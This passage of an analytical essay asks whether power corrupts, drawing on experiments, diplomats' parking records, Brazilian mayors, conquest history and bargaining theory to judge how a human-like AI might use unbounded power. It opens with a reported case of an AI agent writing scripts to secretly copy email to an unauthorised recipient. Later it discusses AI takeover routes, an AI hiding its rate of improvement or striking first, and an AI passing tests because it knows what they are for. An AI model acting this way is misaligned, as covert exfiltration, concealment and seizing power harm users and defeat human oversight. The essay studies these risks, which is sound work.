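According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed a later case in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The behaviour served neither a task nor a score. OpenAI thinks it might have come from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that outsiders plant in text for an agent to read.

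## Studies of how people behave when they hold power

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt could be true for three reasons. Power might change people, so that a decent official becomes worse in office. It might only reveal what they were already like, by removing the penalties that used to make them behave. Or it might attract people who already wanted to take advantage of others.

If we want to use human conduct to predict that of a human-like AI, it matters why powerful people behave badly. If power mostly attracts bad people, the record of powerful humans would make us too pessimistic about an AI that people put in charge, because the AI never competed for the job. If power mostly reveals the character people already had, the AI's conduct would depend on its character, but good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of that character. If power changes people, even a sincerely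 decent AI might not stay decent once it had power.

Watching politicians isn't enough to show whether power corrupts people. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that corruption among the powerful may only mean that corrupt people seek power. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### Why power might loosen restraint

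*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) presents an influential theory that powerful people pay more attention to what they could gain and act with less restraint because they have more rewards and freedom. People without power are more cautious because they face more threats and punishments. For example, a boss interrupts a meeting freely, while a junior employee who wants to interrupt first thinks about how the boss will react.

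Loosening restraint does not necessarily make people selfish, because people also restrain generous impulses. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note in *Interpersonal Power* that power usually brings a sense of entitlement, but its consequences are not always bad. Power can profoundly change the people who hold it, and it can also free them to express the character they already had.

In many of the experiments behind such theories, participants only imagined having power or remembered a time when they had it, and they could often guess what the researchers expected. Some of the best-known results on feeling powerful have also failed to replicate. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. When another team repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015, the pose made people report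 feeling more powerful but did not change their hormones or their choices. Experiments with real power and real money are therefore more useful.

### Dividing money in the laboratory

Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. With one follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which cost the follower 180. Selfish choices therefore always reduced the group's total payout.

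The researchers varied power in two ways, by giving leaders one or three followers and three or four options. These are the estimated chances that a leader would choose a selfish option:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Since chance decided who led, and with how much power, these differences can't come from the kind of person who seeks power. It is less clear that power changed anyone. Bendahan and colleagues think it did, and describe how with a formula for how satisfied a leader is with a choice:

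*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the money the leader starts with, *x* is the number of steps the leader takes to favour himself or herself, and *l* is the gain from each step. The norm, *n*, is the most steps that other people would consider acceptable. Each step beyond it causes the leader discomfort *c*(*p*), which shrinks as the leader's power *p* grows. A leader breaks the norm once *l* is larger than *c*(*p*), so on this account power makes norm-breaking more likely by dulling the leader's conscience.

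But leaders could have behaved this way without any change in conscience. Someone who minds breaking the norm as much as losing 100 points, however much they take, would refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. The effect of having more followers may not show a change in conscience either. The researchers kept the followers' total loss the same, so each of three followers lost only a third as much as a single follower would. A leader who thinks about how badly any one person will suffer would find it easier to take the points from three.

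The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted longer. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% recommended the selfish option. Leaders heard this result and then made 15 decisions in three stages, all starting with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more, and in the third stage the same 72 could choose the very selfish option. Leaders earned $59 on average and up to $98, fairly high stakes for a student experiment.

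Among leaders who had not recommended the selfish option themselves, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. Extra followers made little difference this time. The estimated share of powerful leaders who chose selfishly at every opportunity rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second, a difference that could be chance, and then to 39% once they had the more profitable option. Among the other leaders it stayed at around 14%. The timing suggests that much of the effect came from a bigger temptation.

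*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) provides better evidence that power changes leaders. The experiment varied the same two kinds of power, the number of followers leaders had and the number of options open to them. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, and leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. The first result is hard to explain by temptation alone, because it concerns how leaders thought and not just what they took.

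### Whether good character helps

In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who had scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but additional power made them more selfish by about as much as it did other leaders. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone but did not alter it, so it may only accompany whatever makes some people more responsive to power. The testosterone finding also comes from a single experiment.

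*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study *moral identity*, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity tended to be more selfish, and those with a strong one tended to be less selfish. This suggests that power magnifies a person's character.

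The two findings about character may not conflict, because someone can tell the truth out of habit without thinking of themselves as a moral person. But the study with the hopeful result was about feeling powerful, and people can feel powerful without being able to take anybody's money. So I put more weight on the Swiss experiment for predicting how people behave when they have real power.

### Who wants power

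Studies that assign power at random can't show how much behavior outside the laboratory depends on which people come to hold power. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, studied this selection directly by letting people spend money on the ability to determine what others received. People fell into four types, which differed in how much they would pay for power and which features of it they cared about. Many valued power for its own sake as well as for what they could do with it.

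If people who would abuse power compete harder for powerful jobs, their share of those jobs will be larger than their share of the population. For example, if 20% of people would abuse a position and they are three times as likely as others to seek it, they will make up 43% of the candidates (0.6 ÷ 1.4). But some people may want power only because they dislike having others decide for them. Gidseg's result makes it plausible that selection explains some of the misconduct of real officials, but it doesn't measure how much.

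### Milgram and the Stanford prison

The two most famous experiments on cruelty are weaker evidence about power than their reputation suggests. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons, when 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue. In the comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 82.5% had gone past 150 volts.

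Milgram's finding seems to hold up, at least as far as Burger could test it. But the volunteers were following orders from a scientist who supervised them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tyrant could find helpers, but much weaker evidence of how people act without orders.

In 1971, Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. He concluded that the situation had corrupted them. Thibault Le Texier studied the archives and reported in 2019 that the organisers had coached the guards and told them what result they wanted. Summerfield and colleagues similarly criticise AI experiments in which researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs.

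When Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran another mock prison with the BBC, the guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. Little evidence remains for the claim that a guard's uniform is enough to make an ordinary person cruel. The Stanford experiment still shows that some students will mistreat others when the people in charge encourage it.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

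Parking records from New York are a better test of how people behave when they can't be punished. Diplomats at the United Nations have legal immunity, so until late 2002 they could ignore parking tickets. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied the records of diplomats from 149 countries. In about five years, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, which usually meant blocking a driveway or business entrance.

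The city then gained the right to take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98%. These are the numbers of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some of the countries:

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
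| Canada | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A fall this large and sudden is hard to attribute to a change in the diplomats' characters. Most of them evidently parked illegally because they could, and stopped when they began to be penalized. But diplomats from a good many countries hardly ever parked illegally even when there was no penalty, so something other than the law was restraining them. A simple economic theory of crime predicts that nearly everybody will break a rule in those conditions.

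Fisman and Miguel think diplomats' parking violations largely reflected the norms of their home countries. In their model, diplomats from a country as clean as Norway commit about 80% fewer violations than diplomats from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. The pattern held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, so busy working days don't explain it. It also held after they accounted for income.

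Still, national norms leave a lot unexplained. The simple correlation between a country's corruption ranking and its violations was only 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record even though it scored better than average on corruption, while Colombia and Ecuador scored worse than average but had no unpaid tickets. Some missions were so small that their two legal parking spaces may have been enough.

The diplomats also tended to collect unpaid tickets at a higher rate the longer they stayed in New York. The increase was proportionally fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. This looks like good habits weakening once people realise that offenders go unpunished. The evidence is weaker for the difference between countries than for the overall rise, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each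 diplomat with his or her own earlier record.

The researchers found little sign that Norwegian diplomats kept clean records because they feared trouble at home. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories about diplomats' tickets, mostly about the general problem, and diplomats with many early tickets did not leave their posts sooner. They concede that this evidence isn't conclusive. If the diplomats did fear trouble at home, their clean records are weaker evidence of conscience but further evidence that accountability works.

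### Mayors who could not stand again

People might behave differently when they can steal large sums than when they can park illegally. In Brazil, mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor does not face re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits to compare first-term and second-term mayors. The share of federal money that went missing was 27% lower under mayors who could run again. With average transfers of $2 million, a mayor in a final term stole roughly $55,000 more.

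They explain this with a model in which some mayors are honest and others only behave honestly when it pays. A corrupt mayor in a first term has a chance to steal an amount *r*, but voters will notice and throw the mayor out. The mayor therefore holds back if

*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

where *μ* is what the mayor can expect to steal in a second term, *E* is the value of enjoying the job, and *δ* is less than 1 because the second term is in the future. Suppose *μ* is $60,000, *E* is worth $40,000 and *δ* is 0.9. A second term is then worth $90,000 today, so the mayor turns down a chance to steal $50,000 now, and takes the same chance after re-election. Voters who judged by the first term would have thought this mayor was honest. Developers who test an AI before giving it power face the same difficulty if the AI understands what the test is for.

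Second-term mayors have also won twice and had longer to learn how to steal. To check whether this explained the difference in corruption, Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won with towns where the mayor had barely lost. They also compared mayors with equal political experience, and compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win again. The difference remained. It nearly disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, which suggests that other kinds of scrutiny can deter corruption as elections do.

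*Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) casts doubt on the 27% figure. For the study, GPT-4 read 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. Its assessments agreed with human readers' assessments nearly as well as the human readers agreed with each other. Mayors who could run again were still less corrupt, but the effect was smaller and statistically significant on only one of three measures. The effect was clear in 2003–2004, the period of the original study, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015.

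Dahis and colleagues think that elections had less effect on mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 partly because of prosecutions. Those mayors were more likely to face legal action than mayors elected in 2000 or 2012, and this threat applied in both terms. But they also found that, in one set of data, first-term mayors from the Workers' Party, which was growing quickly at the time, were more corrupt than other first-term mayors. The effect of accountability on corruption seems real, but its size depends a good deal on the place and the decade.

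### From limited power to unbounded power

All these people still answered to somebody. The diplomats had governments that could recall them, the mayors could go to prison, and the students knew researchers were recording their choices. Their power was also narrow and temporary. No experiment has given anyone permanent and total power, so we have to guess how the results would change.

There are some reasons to expect worse behaviour from an unbounded agent. The Swiss leaders became more selfish when they could gain more, and an unbounded agent could gain almost anything. It would also make far more decisions. Someone with a 1% chance of breaking their own rule at each decision has about a 90% chance of keeping it through ten decisions (0.99¹⁰), but almost no chance of keeping it through a thousand. If the agent had total power, a single lapse might do permanent harm.

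On the other hand, an agent that already has everything it wants gains little by taking more from other people. Some people also behave well when they could get away with behaving badly, as the Norwegian diplomats apparently did. But those diplomats had grown up among people who shared their norms and expected to return to them after a few years. An agent that had permanently outgrown everyone else would have no such community to return to.

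## The historical record of conquest, exploitation and restraint

Unlike the students, mayors and diplomats in those studies, peoples and governments have sometimes answered to nobody. Many groups in history have met others too weak to stop or punish them. Often the stronger group conquered or enslaved the weaker one, or drove it off its land. If groups with a large advantage tend to behave this way, an AI with a large advantage over people may do the same to us.

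The argument involves separate claims about ability and willingness. History is fairly good evidence about ability, because how a small force takes control of a large country depends little on why it wants to. History is weaker evidence about the willingness of an AI with alien motives, unless the conquerors had reasons that would apply to almost any agent in their position.

### The gorilla problem and the second-species argument

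Russell's version of the argument is about gorillas. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas happened to start the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have almost no future except the one people allow them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the passage from *Human Compatible* in which Russell calls this the *gorilla problem*.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that people have power over other species because they are more intelligent. If they build systems more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power, forever, over something more powerful than they are. By power, Russell means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. In his account, people could lose that power by giving a very capable machine the wrong fixed objective, even if the machine never developed a will of its own.

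The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a fuller version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He calls it the *second-species argument*, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. It has four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals.
3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
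4. The AIs would then gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. The history of conquest mostly supports the fourth claim and adds least to the case for the second. He admits that his arguments about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he doesn't see how anyone could avoid it altogether. He thinks humans came to dominate the planet through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive. An AI without such a drive might never compete with people, however intelligent it was.

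Carlsmith often uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic". His longer report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and use AI. This difference matters because the fate of the weaker species depends heavily on what the stronger one cares about. People killed mountain gorillas and cleared their forests, then began to protect them, and the gorillas' numbers have risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, even though they had become no better at defending themselves.

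### How small forces took large empires

Human conquests suggest how large an advantage an agent would need to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force can sometimes take over a large region with only moderately better technology and strategy.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, but the city rebelled and he fought his way out with heavy losses. When he attacked again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish made up about 1% of the army that took the city. They later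 broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him and took him hostage. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

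Kokotajlo thinks weapons explain only part of this. The conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had experience of conquest overseas and the people they attacked had none. He concludes that an AI would not need god-like technology to take over. It might begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge by using people who obey it against people who don't.

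One reader objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox had wrecked the Aztec chain of command and killed the previous Inca emperor, and in Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that Afonso had no plague to help him. But Afonso wanted only ports and had better ships than his enemies, so his success doesn't show that Cortés could have taken an empire without smallpox.

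The later epidemics were much worse. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 regional estimates and put the population of the Americas before 1492 at 60.5 million. By 1600, it had fallen by about 90%, to 6.1 million. The starting figure is very uncertain, since estimates for Mexico alone run from under 3 million to over 52 million. The loss took a century, so much of it came too late to help Cortés or Pizarro.

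The Spanish did not plan the epidemics, which killed workers they wanted. A powerful newcomer can destroy a society partly by accident, and an AI could do so whether or not its motives resembled ours. Other parts of the conquest look more distinctively human. In *Conquest*, Winter describes how the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who saw some of the conquest, accused the conquerors of taking pleasure in cruelty. An AI might take no such pleasure, but even if it wanted only the gold, it would still have had a reason to seize the emperor.

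### Slavery, mass killing and farming

Conquerors often want the defeated to work for them. From records of about 36,000 voyages, researchers at the SlaveVoyages database estimate that traders forced 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound mainly for the Americas, of whom about 10.7 million reached land. Until 1820, four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European, according to Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017). Manning, Zhang and Yi (2015), in *Volume and Direction of the Atlantic Slave Trade, 1650-1870*, warn that missing data are still a serious problem, so the exact totals may change.

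About 15% of captives died on the crossing, even though traders had a financial reason to keep them alive. The historian John Harris reports that captives rebelled on at least 10% of voyages. The rebellions rarely succeeded, but because of them traders had to hire more sailors and could afford fewer voyages. By some estimates, this spared about a million other people. Even people in chains could make exploiting them less profitable, but nobody could impose such a loss on an unbounded agent.

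Governments have also killed their own subjects on a huge scale. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle, and later raised his figure for the century to 262 million. He argued that governments kill more when their power has fewer limits. Critics object that he collected high and low figures from many books of uneven quality and settled on a number in between. His total for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is far above what most historians who have used the Soviet archives accept. Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found them much too high as well.

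Even half of Rummel's first total would exceed most estimates of the century's deaths in battle, so the link between unchecked government and mass killing doesn't depend on his exact figures. The link's implications for an unbounded agent are less clear. Stalin and Pol Pot constantly suspected plots and killed many people because they were afraid of losing power. An agent that nobody could overthrow would not have that reason to kill, though it might have others.

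Human power over farm animals is the closest lasting example of unbounded power. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, based on figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Farmed fish probably add around another hundred billion. Very few farmers or shoppers hate chickens, but they want cheap food, and chickens can't bargain for better treatment. Some countries have restricted the worst practices, and the European Union banned the barest kind of cage for laying hens from 2012, but such reforms came late and left most of the industry unchanged.

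Judging by the numbers, ordinary people with ordinary sympathies can do great harm to beings who can't resist, for a fairly small benefit. It is less certain that a human-like AI would see people as people see chickens, since we can explain what we want to it and it might regard us as persons. But the Spanish conquered the Aztecs even though the Aztecs could explain what they wanted.

### Cases of restraint

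The powerful have sometimes restrained themselves despite heavy losses. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation of the late eighteenth century, but it banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign cost Britain an average of nearly 2% of its national income a year, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. A government that cared only about wealth and power would be unlikely to have done this.

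The campaign took a long time to work. *Slave Trade Tables* (2023) gives 1.88 million people embarked between 1801 and 1825, 1.77 million in the next 25 years, and 226,000 in the 25 years after that. According to Kaufmann and Pape, many of the campaigners were religious Dissenters, moved less by a general love of humanity than by a wish to cleanse their own society of sin. For much of the period they held the balance of power between the main parties in Parliament. Their conscience had an effect because ministers needed their votes, whereas a ruler who needed nobody's votes would have acted only if he shared that conscience.

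The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the country should use its monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of the bomb. President Truman did not attack or issue such an ultimatum, even when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948. He seems to have had moral reasons. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

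But the American nuclear monopoly gave Truman limited power. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Truman might have held back for those reasons alone. He had also already destroyed two cities, so the episode shows that a human leader with a decisive weapon may use it and later stop.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied small bands of hunter-gatherers that have no rulers. He found that these bands have would-be bullies, as other societies do, but the other members mock, disobey or expel them, and in extreme cases kill them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak act together to dominate the strong. His evidence suggests that people will resist being dominated, but it is much less encouraging about what a bully would do if left alone. The method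 also requires that no member be stronger than all the others combined. It might work among many AIs of similar ability, but it could not restrain one that could overpower all the others.

### Whether violence has declined

If people have become less violent over time, we might expect a human-like AI to resemble modern people more than conquistadors. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. Homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. He credited strong states, trade, wider sympathy and better reasoning.

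Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied in 2016 that the record of wars doesn't support such a trend. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so several quiet decades are weak evidence of a trend. If wars as deadly as the Second World War occurred at random, at an unchanging average rate of one a century, the chance of having none in the eighty years after 1945 would be *e*^−0.8, or about 45%. Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), likewise found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began. He found that international conflicts had become less frequent after the Cold War, but not over the previous two centuries as a whole.

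These criticisms count strongly against the claim about war, but they hardly affect the evidence on homicide. The decline in homicide supports optimism about an unbounded agent only if people's own motives changed. If states reduced murder by catching murderers, the decline shows that punishment works, and an unbounded agent can't be punished. Pinker gives both kinds of explanation, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

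### Why rational parties fight

Whether the same things would happen between people and AI depends on why they happened. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that wanting the same thing, with nobody to stop them from fighting, isn't enough to explain why rational states go to war. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing at once to the result they expect from fighting. An explanation of the war therefore has to say what prevented that agreement.

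Suppose two sides want a territory worth 100. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. It expects to get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 60. The weaker side expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so it prefers any deal that gives the stronger side less than 80. Any division that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war.

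Fearon describes two main ways such a bargain can fail. In the first, the sides know different things and have a reason to mislead each other. If the stronger side has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 95%, it will want at least 85, but the weaker side will offer at most 80. The stronger side could announce the weapon, but a side without one might say the same, and showing the weapon could help the enemy prepare.

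The other is that the sides may be unable to trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting. Suppose now that people are the stronger side, with a 70% chance of winning against an AI. Everybody expects the AI to improve until its own chance is 95%, and most of the prize's value lies in the future. The AI would gladly promise to leave people 65, since keeping 35 is better than the 20 it expects from fighting now. But once it is stronger, it can expect 85 from fighting, so people can't expect to keep more than 15. They do better to attack now and expect 60. The AI can work this out too, so it has a reason to hide how fast it is improving or to strike first, and the two sides may fight even if neither is cruel or ambitious.

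Fearon considers a third explanation for war, that some prizes can't be divided, but finds it less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that this is another problem of trust, because two people who both want a throne could toss a coin for it if they could trust the loser to accept the result. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke adds that these conditions make war possible but not certain, and that whether a particular war breaks out is largely a matter of chance. Historical cases that look alike may therefore end differently.

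The theory is reassuring only for parties that can hurt each other. As the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100% and its expected losses from fighting approach zero, the least it will accept approaches everything in dispute. The two sides can still reach a peaceful bargain, but it amounts to surrender by the weaker one. Many peoples lost their land through treaties they could not refuse, which fits this explanation better than the idea that conquerors were simply bloodthirsty.

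The calculation also assumes that the stronger side wants as much as it can get. An agent with modest aims, or one that refuses to take what belongs to others, would accept much less than it could win. To predict what the stronger side will demand, we therefore need evidence about its motives as well as bargaining theory, which explains what it can demand.

### Trade and rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AIs with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI that could earn and keep property would have something to lose from a war, and people would have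 a reason to keep trading with it. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Suppose, in the example, that peaceful trade is worth another 30 to each side and that war would destroy it. Once the AI is stronger, it still expects 85 from fighting, but it can now get the same from 55 of the prize plus 30 from trade. It could therefore leave people up to 45, which would give them up to 75 with their own gains from trade. That is more than the 60 they expect from attacking early, so the reason for a preventive war may disappear.

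The proposal works only while the AI gains enough from people. If trade were worth only 5 to it, it would insist on at least 80, leaving people at most 20 plus their 30 from trade. People would then do better by attacking early, as before. Economists point out that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse, because nobody has time to do everything. But this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors cost less than the animals' feed.

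Rights also need someone to enforce them. The Spanish kept their promises to their native allies while they needed an army, then broke them. A defender of the proposal could reply that AIs will also need contracts with each other, and may not want courts that ignore contracts whenever one party is weak. This is plausible if many AIs have similar power, but it offers little protection against an unbounded AI. The proposal therefore seems most useful for keeping the peace before such an AI exists.

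### Which past cases resemble AI

Our estimate of how often the strong attack the weak depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases we base it on. Conquest looks normal among sixteenth-century European expeditions to the Americas, but rare among neighbouring states of very unequal strength today. France, for example, could easily occupy Monaco and shows no sign of wanting to. But France has allies, courts and voters who would object, so its restraint is weak evidence about how an agent without them would behave.

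We are also more likely to remember successful conquests than failures. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases unfairly. After studying Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted there would be a similar story from the same period, and then found Afonso's. He also says that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Forgotten expeditions like this should lower our estimate of how often a small force wins, but they don't affect Kokotajlo's main claim that such conquests sometimes happen.

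Another problem is that human groups usually needed each other. Conquerors in Mexico and Peru wanted people to work in mines and pay tribute. Where settlers wanted land more than labour, as in much of North America and Australia, they more often killed the inhabitants or drove them away. An AI with its own robots would have little use for human labour, but it might want land and electricity. In that respect, the settlers are a closer and more worrying comparison than the slave traders.

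*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the sceptic Michael Shermer's argument that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature, since humans have emotions and computers do not. Zador and LeCun make a similar point about the drive to dominate, and much the same reply applies. Some of the worst episodes in the historical record may be poor guides to an AI with no desire for status or revenge, but such an AI could still want resources, and the bargaining problem would remain.

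Much of the restraint also came from human motives. Truman was horrified at killing children, and the British campaigners were afraid of sin. If an AI had no emotions, we could not assume that it would be as cruel as Cortés or that it would ever feel it had gone too far. A language model is different because it has learned from human writing, which includes the abolitionists' arguments as well as the conquerors' boasts. We can't learn from the historical record which of these would influence the model's behavior more, since no earlier conqueror acquired motives by training on what other people wrote.

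## Thought experiments: a human-like mind with unlimited power

No conqueror in history could copy himself or rewrite his own mind, so we can only imagine what a human-like mind would do with unlimited power. Thought experiments can show what follows from an assumption about people, but they are poor evidence that the assumption is true. Before Milgram ran his shock experiment, he asked psychiatrists to predict the result. They expected about one volunteer in a thousand to go up to the maximum shock, but in the best-known version most did.

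### The Ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, murder the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked, and concludes that the just man had behaved well only because he feared getting caught.

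Glaucon bases this on a theory of where justice comes from. He says the best thing for a person is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge. Most people can't count on the first and fear the second, so they agree not to wrong each other. Glaucon says that justice is this compromise, and that a man strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to accept it. An unbounded agent would be in that man's position. Fearon's theory of war similarly implies that a side that can win without losses has no need to bargain.

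Glaucon doesn't believe any of this himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates eventually replies that a man who abuses the ring becomes a slave to his appetites, while a man who leaves it alone stays in control of himself and is happier. Even if he is right, this only gives people a reason to stay just. People often do things that make them miserable, so they might still abuse the ring.

The diplomats in New York had something like the ring's impunity when they parked, and many of them never abused it. That counts against Glaucon's claim that nobody would resist, though illegal parking is much less tempting than a throne. The ring also falls far short of unlimited power. An invisible man still has to sleep and can only be in one place at a time. Once he is king, he depends on soldiers and servants who know who he is.

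### How far brain emulation has come

A brain emulation might escape these limits, and it would resemble a human mind from the start. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain but not necessarily in the same way. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

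To emulate a brain, researchers would have to record the living brain's activity, then preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them and map every connection. They would then build a computer model from the map and the recordings. All these steps are still difficult. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time, even in a worm with only 302 neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

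The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Some of the company's advisers objected to the announcement. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that one of them, Kenneth Hayworth, had advised Eon not to make such a claim without very good evidence. Another adviser,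 the economist Robin Hanson, reposted Hayworth's criticism. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of emulated people.

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of the underlying fly brain model came from measurement. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024, taking the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from a map of 139,255 neurons. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and gave all the neurons the same firing threshold because nobody can measure it for each cell. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), as it should. They also tested the model's predictions on living flies, and only some were correct.

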